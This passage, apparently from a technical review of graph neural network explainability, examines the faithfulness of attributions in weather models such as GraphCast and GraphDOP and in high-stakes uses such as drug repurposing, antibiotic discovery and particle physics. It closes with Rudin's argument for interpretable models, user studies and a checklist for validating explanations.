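*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known model of this kind. The model covers the globe with 1,038,240 grid points, about 28 km apart at the equator, each with 227 values such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights. It takes the current state and the state six hours earlier, and forecasts the state six hours ahead. To forecast further, it uses its own output as the next input, which is called a rollout. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

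Within each step, the encoder first sends messages from the grid points to nearby mesh nodes. Lam and colleagues built the mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. In each of six rounds, they split every triangle into four, which gave 40,962 nodes in the end. They kept the edges from every stage, so edge lengths range from about 110 km to about 7,000 km. Sixteen layers pass messages along these edges. The decoder then sends each grid point messages from the three corners of the mesh triangle around it, and the network adds the result to the current state.

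Each mesh layer updates a vector for every edge as well as every node:

e′ = ψ( e, h(u), h(v) )

h′(v) = φ( h(v), Σ e′ )

The layer then adds the old vectors to the new ones. It sums messages without dividing by degrees or applying attention, so it meets both conditions of Di Mauro and colleagues, and suppressing an edge's messages gives the same forecast as deleting the edge. An edge score is therefore less ambiguous here than in a GCN, but harder to interpret.

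A message can travel 7,000 km in one layer. Air would have to move at about 325 metres per second to cover that distance in the six hours that the whole step represents. Any mesh node can reach any other in at most 15 edges: six to reach a corner of the icosahedron, three to cross it and six to reach the destination. Every local forecast can therefore depend on the entire globe after a single step. A high score for a long edge shows that the network sent information along it, but doesn't show that any weather moved that way. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) studied the vectors at the mesh nodes and found features that follow the layout of the mesh instead of the weather.

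The number of edges is another obstacle. The encoder, mesh and decoder have about five million edges in total. At 1.5 seconds per step, removing each edge in turn to explain a single six-hour forecast would take almost three months on one chip.

Mesh edges are still worth inspecting for construction errors. *GNN-VIEW* presents a browser tool for this, which its developers tried on the graph of Njord, an ocean model. They found an edge that crosses Wales. They also found missing connections, which edge scores could not have revealed, that left points in the Kara Sea detached from the mesh and cut off the Baltic from the rest of the ocean.

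### Sensitivities in GraphDOP

Weather services begin a forecast with data assimilation, which combines an earlier forecast with new observations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. They have long used derivatives of their physics-based models to do this. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) applies the same tools to GraphDOP, a neural network at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphDOP forecasts directly from observations, including satellite radiances (measurements of radiation from the atmosphere and surface). Its encoders and decoders use graph attention, but a transformer with a sliding attention window carries the state forward in time. Scoring only the graph edges would therefore leave out the main part of the computation.

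The derivatives form a matrix J, the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per input. Automatic differentiation can multiply it from either side:

J · δx = the change in every output after a small change δx in the inputs

Jᵀ · v = the sensitivity of a chosen output, or weighted sum of outputs, to every input

In data assimilation, the forward product corresponds to the tangent linear model, and the backward product, which backpropagation computes, corresponds to the adjoint model. For the three-sensor forecaster with fixed weights, J is the row (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A forward calculation that raises B's reading by 1 returns 0.3, while a single backward calculation returns all three numbers.

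Laloyaux and colleagues used the backward calculation to study a 12-hour forecast of air temperature at Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean. They mapped the forecast's sensitivity to one satellite channel that responds to temperature about 3 km up. After 1,500 training steps the sensitivities were small. After 50,000 they formed a clear pattern, with the larger values west of the island, where the prevailing wind comes from. This change suggests that GraphDOP learned the pattern and that its architecture did not simply impose it.

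A second case was a storm that hit Ireland on 8 November 2022. For the 24-hour forecast of surface pressure, the most important humidity measurements lay slightly to the west, around the storm's position at the time. For the 48- and 72-hour forecasts, they lay further west, around several low-pressure systems.

In both cases, Laloyaux and colleagues judged the maps by eye, against the usual winds or a weather chart. They didn't measure how far the influence had moved, nor did they change an observation and rerun the model to confirm a sensitivity. They call their account of how GraphDOP tracks storms "arguably speculations".

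### Which observations improved the forecast

A sensitivity shows how a forecast would respond to a different observation, but not whether the actual observation helped. Weather services measure this with the forecast sensitivity-based observation impact (FSOI). Let x(i) be an observation, b(i) the value that an earlier forecast predicted for it, and E the squared error of the new forecast. The impact is

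impact(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) · ½ [ ∂E/∂x(i) at b + ∂E/∂x(i) at x ]

A negative impact means that the observation reduced the error. The formula is equivalent to integrated gradients with the earlier forecast as the baseline, the error as the output, and gradients taken only at the two end points of the path.

Suppose the three-sensor forecaster expected a reading of 1.0 at B and got 2.0, so the forecast for V rose from 0.50 to 0.80. If V's true value is 1.0, the squared error fell from 0.25 to 0.04, and B's impact is −0.21. If the true value is 0.5, the impact is +0.09. FSOI therefore doesn't measure how much the forecaster used B, just as the change in error doesn't for a traffic forecast.

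Over the first two months of 2023, most types of observation reduced GraphDOP's 12-hour forecast errors, but two microwave channels that mix surface and atmospheric signals increased them. Laloyaux and colleagues also examined temperature forecasts about 1.5 km above the Antarctic coast. In one-day forecasts, temperature readings from weather balloons contributed 3% of the error reduction and one infrared satellite channel 2%. In four-day forecasts, the balloon readings' share fell to about 0.5% and the satellite channel's rose to 3%. This makes sense because by then the weather has arrived from regions with few balloons.

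Errors in the model also affect these values. GraphDOP runs slightly too cold over northern Canada, so an observation colder than expected was more likely to count as harmful there, even if it was accurate.

Jeon, Kang and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied graph explainers to observation impact in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Observation Impact Analysis in Atmospheric State Estimation*. They built a graph of model grid points and observations over East Asia, with edges between points within 50 km of each other. Their GCN estimated the current wind, temperature and humidity at one height and did not forecast them. They scored the nodes with gradients, Grad-CAM and LRP, then averaged the scores within each of 11 observation types.

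As a check, the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of inputs and measured the loss of accuracy, which was 0.25 for LRP, 0.20 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for plain gradients. They did not compare these results with a random ranking, so it is unclear how much accuracy would have fallen after removing any 10%. They trained the network on eleven days of data and tested it on the next ten. The network was trained to reproduce the output of the Korean assimilation system, so the scores describe the network, and the system it imitates may weigh the observations differently.

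### Explaining a poor rainfall forecast

The *GNN-VIEW* tool can also explain a forecast at a single grid point by attributing it to input values, using either gradient times input, which is fast, or integrated gradients, which is more accurate. Its developers applied it to a GraphCast-style network's six-hour forecast for Hurricane Laura, shortly after the storm reached land in August 2020.

The temperature forecast was accurate, and most of its attribution went to the previous temperature near the same point, partly because the network adds its output to the previous state. The rainfall forecast was poor, and its attribution was spread over many variables. Temperature and geopotential (a measure related to pressure) high in the atmosphere received the most, while humidity and wind near the storm received little. The developers suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that their coarse-grid network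 links rain to large-scale circulation instead of the processes that produce it.

The developers checked the scores in two ways. They first replaced all the trained weights with random ones. The explanations changed substantially, so they depended on what the network had learned. They then replaced the highest-scoring inputs with their long-term averages. This changed the forecasts more than replacing inputs at random or in order of size, both for 50 random forecasts and for the 50 with the largest errors (with a limit per variable). They never replaced the target's own previous value. The network copies that value straight into the output, so any ranking that put it first would have looked good.

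*GNN-VIEW* makes stronger checks than the GraphDOP study, but its deletion test uses the same long-term averages that integrated gradients uses as its baseline. The test and the explainer therefore share an intervention, which Di Mauro and colleagues found can favour an explainer when the inputs are edges. The checks also cover only single six-hour steps.

### Tests from physics

Researchers can use knowledge of the atmosphere to test an attribution map in several ways. Each test can reject some bad maps, but a map can pass for the wrong reason.

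| Test | What the scores should match | What could also pass |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Influence comes from upwind | A map drawn from the wind alone |
| Speed | Influence spreads no faster than air or waves can travel | A circle that grows with lead time |
| Finite perturbation | Changing an input changes the forecast as predicted | A gradient that holds only for small changes |
| Physical adjoint | Sensitivities resemble those of a physics-based model | A map copied from that model |

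A researcher using the speed test has to decide in advance how large a sensitivity counts as influence, because tiny sensitivities to distant observations hardly matter. Air moving at 30 metres per second covers about 2,600 km in a day. By the end of training, the Kerguelen forecast had some sensitivity to observations as far north as 18°S, about 3,400 km away. Air would need to travel at 80 metres per second to cover this distance in 12 hours, or at 40 if the observation came from the start of the 12-hour input window. The speed limit also depends on the variable, because pressure waves travel faster than the wind.

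For a finite perturbation test, a researcher changes part of the input, reruns the network and compares the change in the forecast with J · δx. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) perturbed GraphCast's input at one height at a time on 64 dates and measured the effect up to five days ahead. It took the perturbations from the model's own short forecasts, which keeps them fairly realistic, and included unperturbed runs to measure random variation. The runs were meant to show which heights matter, but they could also be used to check a gradient.

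Realistic perturbations are hard to design. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out that temperature, pressure and wind depend on one another, so changing one alone can produce an impossible atmosphere. They suggest perturbing related variables together.

Higgs and colleagues also describe two comparisons with physical adjoints. For the storm Xynthia, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that a neural network (not a graph network) and a physics-based model were both most sensitive to the same narrow band of moisture. Tian and colleagues (2026) found that GraphCast's derivatives were numerically exact but showed a false sensitivity at the location of the perturbation, lacked the expected structure upstream and overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold.

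The GraphCast result shows why physical tests cannot establish faithfulness. An exact gradient faithfully describes how the network responds to small changes, even if the response is physically wrong, so rejecting the map for looking wrong would hide a fault in GraphCast. Anyone could also trace the wind backwards from Kerguelen and draw a map that passes the direction and speed tests without running GraphDOP. These two tests and the comparison with a physical adjoint measure plausibility. Only the finite perturbation test compares the scores with the network's behaviour, and it covers only the perturbations tried.

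A network can forecast accurately and still have the wrong sensitivities. Higgs and colleagues trained a network on the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic set of three equations whose sensitivities can be computed exactly. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data, but its sensitivities tended to differ most from the true ones in stable regions, where its forecasts were best. Small errors hardly grow in those regions, so a network can forecast well there with many different wrong sensitivities. This suggests that an accurate weather forecast on a calm day is weak evidence of realistic sensitivities.

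### Why sensitivities degrade over a rollout

In a rollout of T steps, the sensitivity of the final forecast to the first input is a product of Jacobians:

J(T) · … · J(2) · J(1)

Errors in the individual factors therefore multiply. If every step weakens a signal by 5% too much, only 54% of the correct sensitivity remains after three days (12 steps) and 13% after ten days (40 steps). If every step amplifies it by 5% too much, the ten-day sensitivity is seven times too large. The later Jacobians also come from states the network predicted, which may already be wrong. Because small differences grow in a chaotic atmosphere, a gradient describes the effect of a given perturbation less accurately as the lead time increases.

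Training may add a bias towards weak sensitivities. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to minimise squared error over rollouts of up to three days, which encourages blurred forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. In workshop slides, Penny argues, without measuring it, that models trained this way have a "dead" Jacobian that suppresses growing perturbations. However, Toedtli reports in a poster that GraphCast accurately evolves small differences between parallel forecasts during data assimilation. Both could be right, since assimilation restarts the model from new observations every few hours, before errors have multiplied over many steps.

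Gradients computed over long forecasts can still be useful. According to Higgs and colleagues, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used gradients through GraphCast to adjust its starting conditions and reduced ten-day forecast errors by 86%. The method recomputes the gradient after every small adjustment, so each gradient only has to be accurate for small changes. The adjustments may partly compensate for GraphCast's own errors, in which case they would not show what was wrong with the original estimate of the weather. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) used a coarser version of GraphCast because of memory limits.

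*Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) computes sensitivities for the state at every intermediate step of a rollout and compares each one with a physical adjoint at the same step to find where they go wrong. Most weather models have no matching adjoint. Their users can instead perturb the starting state, compare the actual change in the forecast with the change the gradient predicts at each lead time, and stop relying on the gradient once the two diverge.

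## What an explanation can justify in a high-stakes decision

People who act on an explanation may conclude that the model used the highlighted edges, that those edges correspond to causes in the world, or that the prediction is correct. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, and a fidelity score is relevant only to the first.

### Three conclusions from one path

*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) presents TxGNN, a GNN for finding new uses for existing drugs. Its graph has 123,527 nodes, including drugs, genes and diseases, and about eight million edges that record known relations between them. For Kleefstra syndrome, a rare genetic condition that causes speech delays and autism, TxGNN ranked the sedative zolpidem first. GraphMask's explanation was a path from the drug to the disease through GABRG2, a gene associated with the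 receptors zolpidem acts on.

A doctor would need to know what TxGNN predicts without this path to conclude that the network used it. Huang and colleagues ran a test of this kind across many predictions, measuring accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect. Accuracy fell from 0.890 to 0.886 when they kept only the edges that scored above 0.5, on average 14.9% of the graph. It fell to 0.628 when they kept only the other 85.1%. The second result is fairly strong evidence that the network relied on the high-scoring edges, because it did much worse without them despite having far more edges.

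These are averages, so they don't show that the path mattered for zolpidem. A direct test would suppress the edges on the path and check whether zolpidem loses its first place, then do the same with an equal number of other edges near the drug. Anyone running this test should also state how they remove edges, because TxGNN averages the messages of each type, so suppressing an edge and deleting it can give different results. TxGNN also supplements its information about a poorly understood disease with information about similar diseases. A path from drug to disease may leave this out, and rerunning the ranking without this step would show how much it contributes.

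Even if zolpidem's rank depends on the path, the drug may not help patients, or it may help them without acting on GABRG2. Researchers would need a placebo-controlled trial to show that it helps, and a further experiment to show that GABRG2 is the reason. They could, for example, block the drug's effect on the receptor and check whether the benefit disappears.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a case in which Zech and colleagues found that their neural network was using the word "portable" on some X-ray images. The word indicated the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help predict disease. An explanation that highlights it is faithful to the network, but using a different machine would not improve a patient's health.

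The third conclusion is that a sensible explanation makes the prediction more likely to be correct, but in the zolpidem case the explanation's plausibility is weak evidence that the drug works. Zolpidem is a sedative, so it initially seems a poor choice for a condition with underactive neurons. However, Huang and colleagues point to anecdotal evidence and some clinical studies in which it temporarily stimulated such neurons, and conclude that the explanation agrees with medical evidence. This makes the prediction worth investigating, but the same path would have looked just as sensible if sedation had been the desired effect.

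Huang and colleagues also compared TxGNN's rankings with the records of 1.27 million patients. Doctors prescribed its top-ranked new drug for a disease more often than chance would suggest, with an average log-odds ratio of 2.26, compared with 1.09 for drugs overall and 2.92 for approved treatments. This supports the rankings, although doctors can also prescribe drugs that don't work. The comparison doesn't show whether predictions with sensible explanations are right more often than others. Testing that would require experts to rate the explanations before anyone knew the outcomes. Researchers would then compare how often predictions with high-rated and low-rated explanations were right, among predictions the network scored similarly.

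### An antibiotic search with laboratory tests

Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, used explanations to choose molecules and then tested them in the laboratory. They first measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and how toxic they were to human cells. They trained groups of GNNs on these results and used them to predict the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 other compounds.

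Wong and colleagues took compounds with high predicted antibiotic activity and low predicted toxicity, and searched each for a rationale, a part of the molecule that accounts for the predicted activity. Their method uses Monte Carlo tree search, as SubgraphX does. Compounds that share a rationale form a possible new class of antibiotics. When the team tested 283 compounds, active ones were more common in the classes based on rationales. One class worked against two drug-resistant bacteria, MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and reduced MRSA infections in mice.

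The explanations were useful here because they led to a prediction that a laboratory could check. If one part of a molecule causes its activity, other molecules with the same part should often be active too. A wrong rationale would have wasted some laboratory work without putting a patient at risk. The results support the link between these structures and antibiotic activity, but they don't prove that the networks used exactly the highlighted atoms. A rationale also doesn't show how a compound kills bacteria, and success in mice is not enough evidence to treat people.

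The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* describes this approach as a significant advance over the earlier discovery of halicin, an antibiotic that a neural network identified without a mechanistic explanation. Halicin's discovery shows that finding an active molecule doesn't require an explanation, since a laboratory can test a prediction without one. The rationales added a reason to look at a whole class of molecules instead of one at a time.

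### A particle detector and masks that failed

In *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025) wanted to know why an accurate network sometimes misidentifies particles. The network, NuGraph2, takes data from neutrino detectors filled with liquid argon. Each node is a "hit", a deposit of energy recorded by the detector, and the network predicts which kind of particle caused it with 95% accuracy. The edges come from Delaunay triangulation, which joins nearby points into triangles, so they need not correspond to anything physical.

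Voetberg and colleagues adapted GNNExplainer to this graph and selected 16 events on which the network did especially badly. They report fidelity scores for one event, in which the network had misidentified an entire particle track. They ran eight versions of the explainer: one for the whole event, one for each of five particle classes, one for the correctly classified hits and one for the incorrect ones. Every Fid+ and Fid− value was between 0.948 and 0.962. A high Fid+ is desirable, but the high Fid− means that the explanation on its own almost never preserved the prediction. The scores for correct and incorrect classifications were also nearly the same, so they did not help explain what had gone wrong.

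Voetberg and colleagues blame redundant edges. As evidence, they found that limiting each node to 20 edges caused no significant loss of performance. A limit of 12 removed about 13% of the edges in most graphs and had a very small effect. Randomly dropping or rewiring edges reduced performance more, so some edges clearly matter more than others.

Redundancy alone doesn't explain the scores well, because it should lower Fid+. In the alarm model where either message is enough, removing one message changes nothing. Another possible explanation is that the masks are nearly uniform. Voetberg and colleagues describe the edge importances as generally uniform, and if every mask value is close to 0.5, the explanation and its complement are almost the same weakened graph. Fid+ and Fid− would then be nearly equal, and both could be high because weakening the messages disrupts the network's predictions.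 Scoring a mask with every value set to 0.5 would test this.

The fidelity test was still useful because it gave the researchers a reason to reject the masks. They learned more from probes, which are small classifiers trained on the network's internal vectors after each round of message passing. The probes showed that most of the information about which hits belong to tracks was present after two of the five rounds. But a probe shows only that information is available at some point in the network, so it cannot establish that the network uses that information or explain a particular mistake.

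### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes. She means models with a restricted form that suits the problem, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms. She disputes the common belief that such models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features.

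One of her examples comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms did. The most accurate models were simple ones.

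Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions while using different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

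Even an accurate explanation may leave out too much. A saliency map shows which part of an image a network responds to, but not what the network does with that part. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one picture of a dog. Researchers who show only the map for the correct class can therefore make a method look more informative than it is.

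Black boxes also make it hard to take outside information into account. A grid operator who knows that a large factory will close tomorrow can check a simple formula to see whether the demand forecast already includes the closure, and adjust the forecast if it doesn't. If the forecast comes from a GNN with a list of edge scores, the operator has to guess the size of the adjustment. Finally, complicated systems create more opportunities for human error. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if people enter 1% of them incorrectly, more than half of all assessments contain a mistake. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, is about as accurate as COMPAS.

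She considers two possible regulations. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She also notes that European rules on automated decisions may require an explanation without making clear whether it has to be faithful.

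The claim that explanations must be wrong applies most clearly to a simple model meant to imitate a complicated one on every input. An explanation of a single prediction only has to account for that prediction. In the three-sensor forecaster, for example, contributions of 0.30, 0.60 and −0.10 add up exactly to the forecast of 0.80, although they cannot be used to predict the next forecast. For deeper networks, Jacovi and Goldberg suggest judging explanations by their degree of faithfulness instead of rejecting every imperfect one.

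Rudin's experience with structured data may also not carry over to every graph. On the UK electricity feeders, the GNN beat separate linear models, but mostly because the GNN shares parameters, so a linear model that also shares parameters would be a fairer baseline. Her weaker proposal would require this kind of comparison, which would take little work compared with training the GNN.

Self-explaining GNNs don't meet Rudin's standard, because the part that selects the explanation is itself a complicated network. Azzolin and colleagues trained such networks to produce explanations that closely matched human annotations but left out attributes the networks also relied on. An inspector who checked only whether the explanations looked right would have approved the networks, even if an omitted attribute had been a patient's sex or ethnicity.

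A truly interpretable model makes it much easier to see what it used, and so to notice a confounder like the word "portable". But it doesn't show that a correlation is causal or guarantee that a prediction is right. A judge who can read all three rules of the reoffending model still doesn't know why younger defendants are arrested more often, or whether a particular defendant will be. Rudin's argument is strongest for routine decisions about people, where simple models perform well and errors do serious harm. It is weaker for a search like Wong and colleagues', where experiments test every prediction that matters. Rudin herself accepts black boxes as part of discovering knowledge.

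### Do people decide better with graph explanations?

Most user studies of graph explanations measure what people like. In *GnnXemplar* (2025), participants compared explanations written as rules with ones drawn as subgraphs. In *GraphXAIN* (2024), machine learning researchers and practitioners rated explanations on qualities such as how satisfying and convincing they were. In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021), participants judged how well a subgraph seemed to reproduce the network's prediction.

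In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), participants chose the best explanation for the sentiment of a film review. The instructions described a good explanation as one that should show the rational cause of the sentiment, with "ordeal" as an example of a decisive word, so the study measured the explanations' plausibility rather than their faithfulness to the model.

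Two small studies measured how explanations affected decisions and reached different results. In the TxGNN study, five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each judged 16 predictions, 12 of which were correct. With explanations, their accuracy rose by 46% (p = 0.04) and their confidence by 49% (p = 0.004). They also took longer, which suggests they engaged with the explanations.

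The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because a participant who accepted every prediction would have been right 75% of the time. If the 46% is a relative increase, it would raise an accuracy of 51% to about 75%. The explanations could therefore have improved accuracy just by making people more willing to agree with TxGNN. Separate results for the four wrong predictions would show whether people also got better at rejecting mistakes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study is needed to cover more kinds of users and uses.

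*Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (Schellingerhout, 2024) reports an experiment with 10 job seekers, 10 recruiters and 10 company representatives. Participants read a CV or vacancy and chose the best match from a list of recommendations, once with real explanations from a GNN and once with random ones. They rated the real explanations slightly higher for usefulness, trust and transparency, but the difference was not statistically significant. They made fewer correct choices with the real explanations than with the random ones.

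Schellingerhout suggests that people relied on their own reasoning and that real explanations sometimes hindered them. Job seekers and recruiters preferred text, but it may not have been the format that helped them most, because text can hide large differences between scores. An attention weight of 0.7 might become "moderately high" and one of 0.2 "fairly low", and readers easily overlook the difference.

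This experiment is also limited because participants were deciding on behalf of someone else, and the "correct" answers may come from recruiters' judgements, which are not objective. Every condition included explanations, so the results cannot show whether either kind was better than none. But random explanations are a valuable control that the TxGNN figures lack. A stronger study would compare real, random and no explanations, include many wrong predictions, and report separately how often people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones.

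### Checks to require before relying on an explanation

The necessary checks depend on the decision. Suppose a model predicts unusually high electricity demand in region A, and an operator has to decide whether to start a reserve power plant. The operator mainly needs to know how often such forecasts are right, and an explanation adds little to that. But if a meter in region B turns out to be faulty, it matters whether the forecast for A used data from B. A faithful explanation is enough to answer this, even if demand in B has no effect on demand in A. If the operator plans to reduce demand in B to lower demand in A, they need evidence that changing demand in B changes demand in A, which a faithful explanation of the model doesn't provide.

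| Check | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|
| Suppress all messages between nodes and measure the change in the forecast | The network barely uses its neighbours, so the edge ranking means little |
| Remove the top edges, by both suppression and deletion, and compare with random edges | The scores don't reflect the network's behaviour, or hold for only one kind of removal |
| Keep the explanation and vary the rest of the graph | The explanation leaves out what the network used, as when a selected node merely encodes the answer |
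| Run the explainer again from other random starts | The search failed, or found only one of several sufficient explanations |
| Replace the trained weights with random ones | The explanation reflects the shape of the graph or the distances, not what the network learned |
| Explain wrong predictions and other classes too | The explanation looks the same whether or not the prediction is right |
| Retrain with several random seeds | A finding about one network passes for a finding about the data |
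| Retrain without edges, and train an interpretable model | The graph or the black box is unnecessary (closing a gate is no substitute, as the English road data showed) |
| Change the supposed cause in an experiment | A useful predictor is not a cause |
| Compare outcomes for predictions with convincing and unconvincing explanations | People mistake a sensible explanation for evidence that the prediction is correct |
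| Test users with random explanations and wrong predictions | Explanations persuade people without improving their decisions |

An explanation's confidence score cannot replace these checks unless someone has tested the score on similar data. For the faulty meter, the first four checks matter most, and they require only the trained network and its input. The operator can also try a range of realistic readings for region B and see how much the forecast for region A changes.

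The operator should decide beforehand how large a change in the forecast would alter the decision. Suppose the reserve plant is needed only when demand exceeds the available supply by 500 MW, and the forecast is well above that limit. If realistic readings for B change the forecast by at most 10 MW, the faulty meter doesn't affect the decision, even if B has the highest edge score.
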